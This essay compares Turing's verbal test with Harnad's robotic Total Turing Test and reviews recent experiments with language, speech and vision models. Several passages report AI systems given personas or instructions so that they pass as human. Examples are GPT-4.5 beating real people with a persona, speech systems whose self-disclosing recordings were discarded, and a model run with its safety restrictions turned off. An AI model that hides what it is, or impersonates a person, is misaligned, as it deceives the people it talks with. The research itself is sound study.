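# Whether a Turing test that requires a body is more demanding than a purely verbal one

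## The verbal test, the robotic test and the problem of other minds

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine can think by testing whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. In the usual form of this Turing test, called the "verbal test" here, the judge and the candidate exchange only typed words. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that words are not enough and proposed a "Total Turing Test". Only a robot could take it, because the candidate has to match people in what they do with their bodies as well as in what they say.

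Harnad held that a test that includes a body requires just what people already require of one another before they credit somebody with a mind, and that it guards against reading too much into a machine's symbols. He did not present it as a higher standard, though it looks more demanding than a purely verbal test. Weighing his claims requires knowing what each test involves and why anyone would want such a test.

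### Turing's game and the hidden body

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and might claim to have a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. They send typed answers by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

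That is only the first version of the game. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) counts four pairings in Turing's paper: a man imitating a woman, a machine imitating a woman, a machine imitating a man and a machine imitating another machine. The familiar five-minute test comes from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. He never specified how many interrogators there should be. Gonçalves concludes that Turing was running a thought experiment, and that nobody has held a real Turing test, because a valid candidate must not be specially prepared for the game. This conclusion seems to me stronger than Turing's text supports.

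Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He also imagined a machine, programmed for the game, that deliberately makes arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

Turing hid the machine's body because doing so draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Even if engineers could make a material just like human skin, he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in it. He did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty competition, any more than he would penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast of their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", a rule that Harnad's test reverses.

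Turing did not think that restricting the test to written questions and answers limited it much, because the method seemed to him suitable for covering "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the player declines), a chess problem and a sum. The player takes about thirty seconds to do the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred.

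*Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) traces the idea back beyond the 1950 paper to a 1948 report, in which Turing rejected building a complete artificial human as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to study a "brain" with, at most, organs of sight, speech and hearing. The same report describes a game of chess between two rooms, in which a weak player has to guess whether the moves come from another weak player or from an operator following written rules by hand. Chess suited the purpose because players can send moves as text, which, according to Temtsin and Bartneck, keeps the judge from relying on voice, appearance or anything else not directly relevant to intellectual performance.

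Turing left the body out of his test but allowed that a body might help in making a machine that could pass. He thought that legs and eyes were not essential to educating a machine, and cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as proof that teaching needs only some means of two-way communication. Yet on the last page of the 1950 paper he suggested that one might give a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try this approach as well as starting with something abstract like chess.

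### Other minds

The case for judging a machine by its behaviour starts from what philosophers call the problem of other minds, which is that we can observe what other people do but not what they experience. A person can watch a friend wince, hold her jaw and telephone the dentist, but cannot feel her toothache. In principle, the friend could behave exactly as if in pain and feel nothing. People nevertheless treat one another as having thoughts and feelings on the basis of behaviour.

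Turing addressed the problem of other minds in his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same would be true of other people. People usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" rather than argue the point forever, and Turing expected Jefferson to accept the test rather than give up the convention.

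Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, took the difficulty more seriously. Physicists have a reason to believe in things they cannot observe, such as the superstrings of some theories, if a theory fails to predict the data without them. Harnad argued that there is no such reason to believe in minds, because every observation of a creature's behaviour, and every theory of its brain, fits equally well with its merely acting as if it had a mind. He concluded that he had, strictly, no evidence for any mind but his own. Harnad (2012), in *Minds, Brains and Turing*, is milder, calling it "highly probable", though not certain, that other people think. The difference matters for what a test could show, since an uncertain judgment can still rest on better or worse evidence.

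Either way, he reaches the same practical rule. If people attribute minds to others only because others' behaviour is indistinguishable from their own, they have no grounds for refusing the same benefit of the doubt to a robot whose behaviour is also indistinguishable from theirs. The rule doesn't specify how much behaviour to compare.

### The Total Turing Test

Harnad's test requires the candidate to do "everything that real people can do" in the real world of objects and people. A person must also be unable to distinguish how it does these things from how real people do them. His main reason is that people do far more than converse. They also perceive, identify, handle, sort and find their way among real things, and a conversation by teleprinter includes none of this. Harnad calls these non-verbal abilities robotic or sensorimotor capacity. He abbreviates the verbal test as TT and his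 own as TTT.

Harnad's second reason for requiring all human abilities at once is that it reduces the number of wrong designs that could succeed. For him, the point of building a candidate is to find out how minds work, and there are many more ways to produce a fragment of human ability than to produce the whole. A program that only plays chess may work on principles that have no bearing on a creature that also cooks, argues and ties its shoes. Harnad compared such programs to laws of motion that hold only for some objects in some situations. One could invent any number of these laws, and nearly all would be useless as steps towards the true ones.

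The pairing of speech with action goes back to René Descartes, whose *Discourse on Method* (1637) offers two ways to tell a human being from a machine with human organs and shape. The first is a test of language. In the extract given in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, Descartes allows that a machine might utter words when someone touches it in a certain place, and even ask what the person wants, but says it could not give a sensible answer to whatever anyone says to it, as the dullest of people can. The second is a test of action. A machine might equal or beat us at some things, but would inevitably fail at others because it lacks the general understanding that lets people cope with "all the contingencies of life". Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, a reply to Harnad, matches Descartes's language test to Turing's and his action test to Harnad's.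 Descartes took failure as proof that there was no mind. Hauser points out that Turing instead attached weight to success, and conceded that a machine might do badly at the game because it thinks in a manner very unlike ours.

Harnad (2001) later placed the verbal test (T2) and the robotic test (T3) on a scale in *Minds, Machines and Turing*. The scale's lowest level is labelled with a small "t", for "toy".

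| Level | What the candidate has to match | What could still give it away |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as chess | Almost anything else a person does |
| T2 | Everything people can do by exchanging words | Any task that takes more than words |
| T3 | Everything people can do outwardly, words included | Its insides, such as chips in place of brain tissue |
| T4 | Our internal workings too, so closely that surgeons could swap parts | Its synthetic materials |
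| T5 | Every physical respect, down to the molecules | Nothing that any observation could detect |

At every level up to T3, the candidate must do what we do but need not look like us. The distinction between ability and appearance is not perfectly clean. Harnad counts facial expression, but not the shape of the face, among the abilities a robot must have, and he allows that blushing and pupil dilation arguably belong there too. He suspected that Turing kept to words for fear that a robot's appearance would hopelessly bias the judges. In 1991 he thought this danger had shrunk because cinema audiences had grown fond of robot heroes. Experiments can check this guess about how people react to robots.

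Harnad requires the candidate to be able to keep going for a lifetime, with many people, in both the verbal test (T2) and the robotic test (T3). A five-minute session or an evening at the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversation programs, is not enough. He wrote that fooling 70 per cent of the judges on one occasion is scientifically meaningless. The candidate must really have the capacity, and real people must be unable to tell its performance from a person's. In a short session, a candidate could meet the second requirement without meeting the first, because a judge may fail to notice a missing ability. This is less likely over a lifetime, but a lifelong test would take too long to run, so any actual experiment takes only a small sample of what Harnad requires.

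Harnad sets the standard at T3. He rules out t1 because too many wrong designs could pass it. He rules out T2, at least for a candidate that is purely a computer program, because of John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers letters in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. He argues against requiring more than T3 with a thought experiment of his own, in which you learn that nine friends you have known for forty years are all man-made. Three match people only in outward performance, three also in their internal workings, and three in every physical respect. Harnad asks which of them you could now safely strip of their civil rights, and he expects the answer "none".

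Harnad argues that some details of the brain must be essential to having a mind and others not, but that we can tell which only by seeing which ones accompany the right behaviour. For example, a doctor trusts faint brain activity in a comatose patient as a sign of a mind because earlier patients with the same activity woke up and repeated what they had heard. Brain science may therefore help engineers build a robot that passes T3, but on his view T3 is still the way to determine whether they have succeeded.

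The point about method is the better of the two. The story of the nine friends shows that decent people would not risk wronging someone who might have a mind, but it doesn't show that all nine have one. Harnad admits in a footnote that most of us would also hesitate to pull the plug on a lifelong pen-pal who turned out to be a computer. If this reluctance settled the matter, the verbal test (T2) would be enough. Harnad moves from the verbal test to the robotic one (T3) because of the Chinese Room and the range of things people can do, so the case for T3 depends on how well those reasons hold up.

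### Two claims and a caveat

Harnad's first claim for the Total Turing Test is that it is "no less (nor more) exacting" than the everyday methods by which people judge whether others have minds. He describes it as a more rigorous and systematic version of those methods. His test is clearly stronger than the verbal test, as he says. One can accept that ranking and still doubt that ordinary people require anything like the whole of human performance before deciding that a neighbour or a dog has a mind.

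Harnad's other claim is that the robotic test can "immunize against the kind of overinterpretation of symbols" to which the verbal test is prone. He means crediting a system with a meaning that the interpreter has supplied. His example is that people readily believed chimpanzees could speak once they had projected an English translation onto the animals' symbols. People are apt to do the same with fluent text. If a robot has to pick out the objects its words refer to, the interpreter can check the words against the objects it picks.

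Harnad wrote in 1991 that no Turing test of any kind can guarantee that a body has a mind. He repeated in 2001 that a robot might pass T3 and still be mindless, a possibility that hardly troubles anyone with other people but becomes more serious the less a candidate resembles us.

### Three meanings of "demanding"

Whether the robotic test is more demanding depends on what one means by the word, and three meanings need keeping apart.

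A test is harder to pass than another if fewer candidates can do what it requires. Harnad's robotic test cannot be easier than the verbal test, because his robot must be able to do everything a pen-pal can do. But Harnad suspected that nothing could keep up the conversation for a lifetime without also having a robot's abilities. If he is right, the robotic test is no harder than the verbal one.

A harder test is not necessarily better evidence that a candidate who passes has a mind. If we added Turing's beauty competition to the verbal test, fewer machines would pass, but those that did would be no likelier to think. An extra requirement helps only if mindless candidates fail it more often than candidates with minds do, and the problem of other minds leaves us no independent way to tell which candidates have minds. Hauser asked Harnad how more behaviour could be better evidence of a mind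 if behaviour is no evidence at all. Harnad answered that T3, the robotic test, is a better target for engineers trying to reproduce human abilities, and a better check on whether they have done so. He added that failing such a test could count against a candidate, but that we never have positive evidence of consciousness except in our own case. Harnad thus defends the robotic test as a research goal but concedes much of Hauser's point about evidence.

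Harnad thought a robot would be easier to catch out than a machine that only exchanges text, partly because a robot has more to get right and partly because it gives the judge more to go on. Turing's screen reflects the opposite worry, that seeing a machine may sway people for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Both could be true of the same robot, since one judge might notice its clumsy grip while another is won over by its face. When the judge has to say which candidate is human, experimenters can at least count the mistakes, because they know which candidate was the machine.

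## Whether passing a verbal test already requires a body

The robotic test includes the verbal one, so it is strictly harder only if some candidate could pass the verbal test and still fail the robotic one. An example would be a program that could exchange letters with someone for a lifetime but could not find a teacup on a table, even after engineers gave it a camera and an arm.

Harnad doubted that anyone could build a program that passes the verbal test without a body. A successful pen-pal's robotic abilities might be "latent", never seen by the judge, but it might still need them to produce the conversation. Hauser named this idea Harnad's Conjecture and stated it as a causal claim that nothing can have the linguistic abilities the verbal test examines without the sensorimotor abilities the robotic test examines. One can accept this claim and still find a bodiless pen-pal conceivable.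 Harnad allowed that linguistic communication could be mindless symbol manipulation "in principle (though perhaps not in practice)".

Part of his support for the conjecture comes from biology. Many species perceive and handle things without having language, but he knew of none that has language and cannot perceive or handle things. This fits the conjecture, but it is weak evidence about machines. Animals have to find food and avoid predators, so one that could only talk would not survive long, even if language itself didn't require any other ability. Machines can have an ability without the bodily functions that accompany it in animals, as pocket calculators do with long division.

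Harnad also found it hard to imagine a candidate chatting coherently about the objects in the world "till doomsday" from hearsay alone, without ever having encountered an object. A dictionary defines words only with more words, and he thought a talker needed some direct contact with things to get beyond them. This is a reason to think that a machine without such contact would not understand its words, but a much weaker reason to think that it would run out of sensible things to type, which is what the conjecture requires.

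Harnad's wording also conflates two things that a talker might need: the ability to deal with objects and past experience of dealing with them. A person completely paralysed by an accident has the experience but has lost much of the ability, while a new robot might have the ability but no experience. The psychologist Robert French based his argument on past experience.

### Dry leaves, ring fingers and Coca-Cola

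French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argued that a machine could pass Turing's test only if it had experienced the world as people have. He proposed exposing machines that had not by asking "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. One example is to rate dry leaves as hiding places from 0 to 10. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but anyone who crawled under a pile of them as a child understands the question, and French suggested a rating of about 4. Other questions use made-up words, such as "Flugly", which people can tell without consulting a rule is a plausible name for a teddy bear and a bad one for a glamorous film star.

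Before the test, the interrogator puts fifty to a hundred questions of this kind to people from the same culture as the human player and works out their average answers. During the test she asks both players the same questions and picks as the human whichever player's answers come closer to the averages. She can also time their reactions. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". French thought that practically the only way for a machine to reproduce all such differences was to have lived as we do.

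French argued that nobody could write a rule to exclude these questions, even if they seem unfair because they have so little to do with intelligence. Jokes, advertising slogans and lines of poetry depend on the same associations, and the interrogator in the sample dialogue in Turing's paper asks about a phrase in a Shakespeare sonnet.

Ten years later, French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, used the argument against Harnad. He argued that the screen need not be removed, because a typed test can already detect differences between bodies. His interrogator asks the players to press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to part the other fingertips one pair at a time. People discover by trying it that the ring fingers will not separate, but a machine without hands would need a detailed theory of human muscles to know this. Another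 question is whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold water on the head, a slap on the backside, a sleeping foot waking up or a mouthful of cold soup. Everyone he asked chose the foot.

Questions like these make the verbal test stricter in one respect than the robotic test Harnad intended. His robot has to handle things as well as we do but need not share the oddities of our anatomy. A robot whose ring fingers parted easily could still tie shoelaces, but it would give French's interrogator the wrong answer unless it knew enough about human hands to lie. The robotic test also allows every question that the verbal test allows, so Harnad's robot would need either tendons like ours or a good knowledge of them to pass.

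French accepted that a test this strict would fail some intelligent candidates, and he illustrated the problem with a parable. The inhabitants of a Nordic island, who have never seen anything fly except seagulls, agree to certify as flying only what they cannot distinguish from a seagull on a radar screen. Bullets and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters and bats. French concluded that Turing's test similarly detects only intelligence as humans practise it. A man born with eyes on his knees would fail because he would have unusual views about long trousers and falling off bicycles. So would many intelligent people from other cultures or with disabilities. These false negatives did not trouble French, because he thought that failing the test proves nothing. If so, a machine that fails because it lacks a human body may still have a mind.

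French's argument does not show that the machine itself must have had the experiences. The interrogator sees only typed reports of experience, and people have been writing such reports for centuries. French was right that programmers could never enter all our associations by hand, but a machine that extracted them from people's writing would not need them to.

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried this with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. Turney's program measured how strongly two words go together by comparing how often they actually occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

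score = log₂ [ p(a and b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that a page contains the first word, p(b) the probability that it contains the second, and p(a and b) the probability that it contains both. If the words occur independently, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0. The more often they appear together relative to chance, the higher the score.

For "Flugly", Turney used a simplified version, which looked for capitalised words beginning with "Flu" near the word for the thing named. The search found them on 421 of 508,833 pages that mentioned teddy bears, 4 of 21,682 that mentioned accountants and movies, and 1 of 12,216 that mentioned glamorous actresses. Converted to a scale from 1 to 10, these proportions gave ratings of 10 for the teddy bear, 2 for an accountant in a comic film and 1 for the actress. French had ranked the three in the same order.

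This success is weakly supported. Two of the three ratings together rest on five web pages. The search pattern also matches "Fluffy", which probably explains many of the teddy bear results, though French himself had attributed the appeal of "Flugly" partly to its resemblance to "fluffy". Turney also decided how to turn each question into a search, though he fixed the method beforehand and allowed himself only one try.

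A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed on even simple questions because it could not consider context or how the words in a question relate to one another. It added that a clever interrogator would unmask the machine anyway. The objection about context applies to a program that only counts neighbouring words, but it is weaker against a large language model, which learns to produce language from vast amounts of text and processes each word in light of the words around it.

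### Hauser's dilemma

French and Harnad agreed that a machine would need a body to converse well enough to pass a verbal test, but disagreed about whether there was then any reason to test the body too. Hauser had already posed this problem to Harnad as a dilemma in 1993.

If the conjecture is true, nothing can have our linguistic abilities without our sensorimotor abilities, so a candidate that passes the verbal test has shown that it has both. Harnad's test, which also tests the sensorimotor abilities directly, would then be unnecessary.

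If the conjecture is false, a candidate could have a full command of language but be unable to pour tea. It could then fail Harnad's robotic test by dropping the pot, so the test would not be a valid measure of linguistic ability.

The reasoning is sound for ideal tests, where passing means having the ability, but actual tests only sample behavior. If the conjecture is true, a program that cannot deal with objects must eventually reveal this in conversation, but that might take twenty years, while a request to lay the table might expose it in a minute. So the robotic test could be worth running even if it is redundant in principle.

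If the conjecture is false, Harnad can still defend his test as a research goal, but that doesn't help anyone tell whether a fluent machine understands its own words.

Hauser suggested a possible defence of Harnad's position. A machine without a body might produce all the right words and understand none of them. Harnad's conjecture that a body is necessary would then be false of linguistic behaviour but might still be true of understanding, and the robotic test might identify the candidates that really understand. Hauser, who rejected Searle's Chinese Room argument, observed that Harnad's case would then depend entirely on accepting that argument.

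Taking this route would also make Harnad's conjecture harder to test. Experiments can count against a claim about behaviour, but if the conjecture is about an understanding that need not show in behaviour, no conversation with a machine, however long, could count against it.

### Five minutes with a language model

When Hauser wrote, no machine could sustain an open conversation, so nobody could say from experience which half of the dilemma applied. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have since supplied some evidence in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

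In the three-party test, each judge exchanged typed messages with two hidden partners at once, knowing that one was a person and the other a machine. After five minutes the judge had to say which was the person. If judges can't tell the difference, they should pick the machine about half the time. Jones and Bergen recruited 284 participants, 126 students at the university and 158 people from an online platform, and ran 1,023 games.

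Some of the language models were told little more than that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others also had to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture and slang. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports the results of these games and of a later series in which 205 new participants talked for fifteen minutes instead of five.

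| Machine | Persona | Judges picked it as the human (5 minutes) | Judges picked it as the human (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

With its persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as human more often than the real people it competed against, but without the persona it lost nearly two-thirds of its games. The persona changed the model's manner without giving it any new experience of the world, and many judges relied on manner. They tended to pick a partner as human if it made small spelling mistakes, did not know something, or answered directly and informally.

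Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the machines. This result bears most closely on Harnad's conjecture, because if a talker needs direct acquaintance with the world, a machine that lacks it should do badly on such questions. But most judges relied on small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. A judge who asks a stranger about the local weather cannot check the answer, so any plausible one will do. The result is therefore better evidence that machines can fake experience of the world than that they have it.

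One comparison gives French a little support. The students did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because a student judge and a student partner could ask each other about the campus. People usually learn about a campus by being there, and French had this kind of knowledge in mind. But the knowledge is local rather than bodily, since a person who had never been to San Diego would have failed on the same questions.

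Jones and Bergen's experiments refute the claim that a machine needs a body to pass a short verbal test with ordinary judges. They do not refute Harnad's conjecture, which concerns a test that could last a lifetime. LLaMa-3.1 was the only language model in both the shorter and the fifteen-minute games. Judges picked it as the human 56 per cent of the time in each, while ELIZA's share fell from 23 to 17 per cent in the longer games. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent and GPT-5's 59 per cent belong to different models, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to the longer conversations alone. These results give no sign that judges would have identified LLaMa within twenty minutes, but they do not show whether it could pass a test lasting years.

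These games also had no interrogator of the kind French described, with a long list of rating questions and a table of human averages. Dolan mentions that computer scientists might be better judges than the general public, but only as a subject for future research.

If machines failed a much longer test, that would not necessarily support Harnad's conjecture either. A model that had forgotten by March what a friend told it in January would fail because it lacked a memory rather than a body. To support the conjecture, the mistakes would have to disappear when engineers gave the machine the ability to perceive and handle things, and persist when engineers improved it in other ways.

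### What machines borrow from people with bodies

In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2025) admits he is surprised by how well language models do. He holds that the program does not understand what it produces, and that nobody yet understands how it can do what it does. He tries to explain its success without giving up his view that words need grounding.

Harnad's explanation starts from two ways of learning what a word refers to. A child can learn "cat" directly, by meeting cats and finding out through trial and error which animals count. People can also learn a word indirectly, from a description, if they already know what the words in the description refer to. He insists that indirect learning must rest on direct learning somewhere in the learner's past. GPT-4 has never learned a word directly, so in his view its words have no grounding, however many definitions it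 can give. They are "parasitic on the grounding of the authors" whose writing went into its training, just as the words in a dictionary depend on what its lexicographers knew. A reader who has met cats can therefore still learn about them from GPT-4's descriptions.

Harnad's other suggestions are more tentative, and he calls them hunches. He thinks that language in enormous quantities has regularities that help a machine. Definitions are circular, which ties words to one another. Producing language and comprehending it mirror each other. Sentences, taken in bulk, may partly resemble what they describe, a property he calls iconicity. He also points to a similarity between how neural networks learn categories and how people come to perceive them, and perhaps to a conjecture by the linguist Noam Chomsky about the laws of thought. Finding out how much each of these contributes, if anything, would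 take experiments.

Harnad's view has changed since 1991, when he found it hard to imagine that hearsay could sustain a coherent conversation about the world. Now he is explaining why hearsay works so well. He still thinks bodies are indispensable, but they can be those of the people who wrote the text. This weaker claim is easy to accept, and it gives no reason to call the robotic test redundant. If a machine can get what it needs from text written by people who have laid tables, it may be able to pass the verbal test without being able to lay one. Harnad can still insist that such a machine would not understand what it was typing, which is the position Hauser had sketched for him.

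Researchers can measure how much a machine can borrow. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this with a task very like French's rating game, although they were studying concepts, not the Turing test. They took about 4,442 words that thousands of people had rated for earlier studies, gave four language models the same instructions, and had each model rate the words four times.

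Seven of the rating scales concerned qualities such as whether a word is pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine. Six concerned the senses, for example how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Five concerned action with particular parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso. Since people disagree about such ratings, Xu and colleagues used the level of agreement between people as their standard. A model met it on a scale if there was no credible evidence that the model agreed with individual people less well than they agreed with each other.

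| Model | Training material | Non-sensorimotor scales met (of 7) | Sensory scales met (of 6) | Motor scales met (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither of the two models trained only on text met the human standard on any sensory or motor scale. Together, the four models met the standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. An interrogator with these human ratings could have identified GPT-3.5 by asking about smells and movements, much as French had predicted.

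GPT-4's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a machine needs a body. It was trained on pictures, and Xu and colleagues found that its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely connected with vision. The strength of a scale's connection with vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in that advantage, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. But GPT-4, which has never tasted anything, also agreed with people about taste almost exactly as well as people agreed with one another, and taste has almost no connection with vision in human ratings. Pictures are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and Xu and colleagues caution that companies disclose too little about training to isolate their effect.

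These four models date from 2022 and 2023, and later work suggests that a machine can acquire more of this knowledge without a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improved models' judgments about the senses and movement. The models borrowed this knowledge from people's own reports of how things feel to them. People also borrow knowledge of this kind, and Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note that anyone can acquire new concepts from language alone as well as by seeing, tasting or grasping.

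Ratings may also be too easy a test. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared 21 language models with people on abstract concepts, which some psychologists think rest on bodily and emotional experience, as concrete ones do. When asked to list a concept's properties freely, the models gave answers that differed from people's by a large and consistent margin. They came closer to people when asked to rate how far a concept rests on such experience, and larger models came closer still. Two models also had internal features that corresponded to these kinds of experience, so a model may have the relevant information but not use it when it answers an open question.

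An interrogator trying to identify a current model might therefore do better to ask what the word "justice" brings to mind than to request a score out of ten. She would still detect only a difference from the human average, which French's man with eyes on his knees would also show.

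## How close robots come to human performance

Adding perception and movement makes the test harder for today's machines, but how much harder depends on the ability added. A language model can already pass for a person in a five-minute typed conversation. Having to look at photographs hardly makes machines easier to tell from people. They do worse when they have to speak aloud, and far worse when they have to jump or make a bed.

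Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, so each experiment covers only a small part of what Harnad requires. Some experiments measure whether people can tell a machine's performance from a person's, while others measure whether the machine completes the task.

### Speech

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a spoken version of the Turing test, whereas Turing had meant a teleprinter to hide the voice. They tested nine speech-to-speech systems current in 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Such systems listen to a person talking and reply aloud. Twenty-eight volunteers talked with them in a recording studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds at a time.

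In pilot runs, the systems kept mentioning that they were assistants. The researchers therefore had some volunteers open with an opinion, for example that they couldn't understand why anyone showers in the morning. In other conversations they told the system to play a part, such as the volunteer's mother discussing an exam grade. They threw out any recording in which a system still revealed what it was.

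They also gathered conversations between two people and made 144 artificial ones by having text-to-speech programs read scripts aloud. Some scripts were lightly edited human conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. Then 397 people played an online game in which they listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was a person or a machine.

The players made 2,968 judgments and got about 73 per cent of them right. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent in the typed test was instead how often judges picked the machine as the human. The players recognised real people as human in 87 per cent of the English conversations and 70 per cent of the Chinese ones. The nine systems passed for human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time.

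The machines performed this badly even though much of the design favoured them. Li, Gao and colleagues evened out the pauses between turns, which hid slow replies. They also removed many of the human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems could not yet do that. The judges only listened, so they could not ask awkward questions.

The researchers had crowd workers rate the conversations on 18 features to find out what gave the systems away. The systems came close to people in logical coherence and in remembering what had already been said. They did poorly on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. They also agreed, apologised and thanked people too much, and their speech sounded like written prose.

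Gushing and stiff phrasing are faults of wording that would also show up in a typed conversation. GPT-4.5 did much worse in the typed test without its persona, so the speech systems might have done better with a more carefully written one. The artificial conversations also suggest that the voice was only part of the problem. Judges spotted 64 per cent of them but 84 per cent of the conversations with speech-to-speech systems, although both used synthetic voices. The comparison is rough because the voices came from different programs.

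The judges most familiar with AI were also right more often, 79 per cent of the time compared with 64 per cent for the least familiar. If people continue to get used to these voices, the same machine will be easier to detect in a few years.

Machines have since got better at the kind of overlapping talk that Li, Gao and colleagues left out. Tavus' *Griffin*, an announcement by a San Francisco video company, reports that 48 per cent of the people who spoke to the company's new model on live video calls took it for a real person. According to 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, 26 of the 54 people thought they were talking to a human after a one-minute call, whereas the company's previous system had fooled only 2.4 per cent. The new model can murmur agreement or interrupt while the other person is still speaking, and it generates a moving face and body from a single photograph.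 Tavus has restricted it to a small group of trusted testers because people mistake it for a human so easily.

Each of these callers met only one partner, so the 48 per cent score has to be compared with how often the same callers would have accepted a real person as human. It would be near-perfect if each judge had to choose between a person and a machine. In the speech test, judges accepted real people 70 to 87 per cent of the time. By that standard, the model has improved enormously but is still some way short of human performance.

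The video call also tests fewer bodily abilities than it seems to. The model has to produce the right facial expression at the right moment, as Harnad's robot would, but the tester can't hand it an object such as a cup.

### Sight

The largest set of comparisons that includes vision is in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2025 preprint by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues that *Nature Human Behaviour* published under a new title in October 2026. The team collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI programs on three language tasks and three vision tasks. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then tried to tell which answers came from people.

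For the vision tasks, people and programs named the main colour of a picture, listed three things they saw in it, or moved their gaze around it. An eye tracker recorded where the people looked, and the programs predicted a path of their own. In the language tasks they wrote captions for pictures, gave the first word that another word brought to mind, or held a conversation. The preprint gives these results for the human judges:

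| Task | People's answers judged human | Machines' answers judged machine | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming the main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three objects | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Looking around a picture | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Guessing would give an average score of 50 per cent. The judges did only slightly better on every task, and about as well on vision as on language. Most of the programs are now old (the conversation task included GPT-3.5), so current ones may be even harder to detect.

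These results don't show that the programs see as people do, because the tasks gave the judges so little information. In the colour task, a simple formula that summarised the colours in the picture fooled the judges 34 per cent of the time, though no one would say a formula can see. In the eye-movement task, the judges scored exactly 50 per cent when the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures as a check. They detected something badly wrong, such as a gaze fixed on one random spot, 82 per cent of the time. But people have no practice in reading one another's eye movements, so a machine can pass this test without being very good at looking.

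A simple classifier detected differences that the judges missed. Given the captions without the pictures, it recognised 72 per cent of the human ones and 83 per cent of the machine ones. Harnad's test depends on what people can notice, so a candidate could pass it and still differ from us in ways that a program would detect.

Letting judges ask questions had a much larger effect than switching from language to vision. Zhang and colleagues built an app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time, on topics the judge chose. The judges identified both correctly every time, even when the person was trying to sound like a machine. Some of the clues were crude. The model sometimes said it was an AI, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing. In a follow-up, the researchers used Llama 3 and turned off its safety restrictions. The judges made mistakes with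 this model, but fewer as the conversation went on.

None of the vision tasks let a judge, for example, hold up a kettle, turn it round and ask what was wrong with the handle. A judge would learn far more about a machine's sight this way than by reading a one-word answer such as "blue".

### Movement

A humanoid robot's metal shell identifies it as a robot even when it is standing still. To test movement alone, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Motion Turing Test*, used software to estimate the pose in each frame of videos of people and robots and redraw it as a featureless human figure, then showed raters only these figures.

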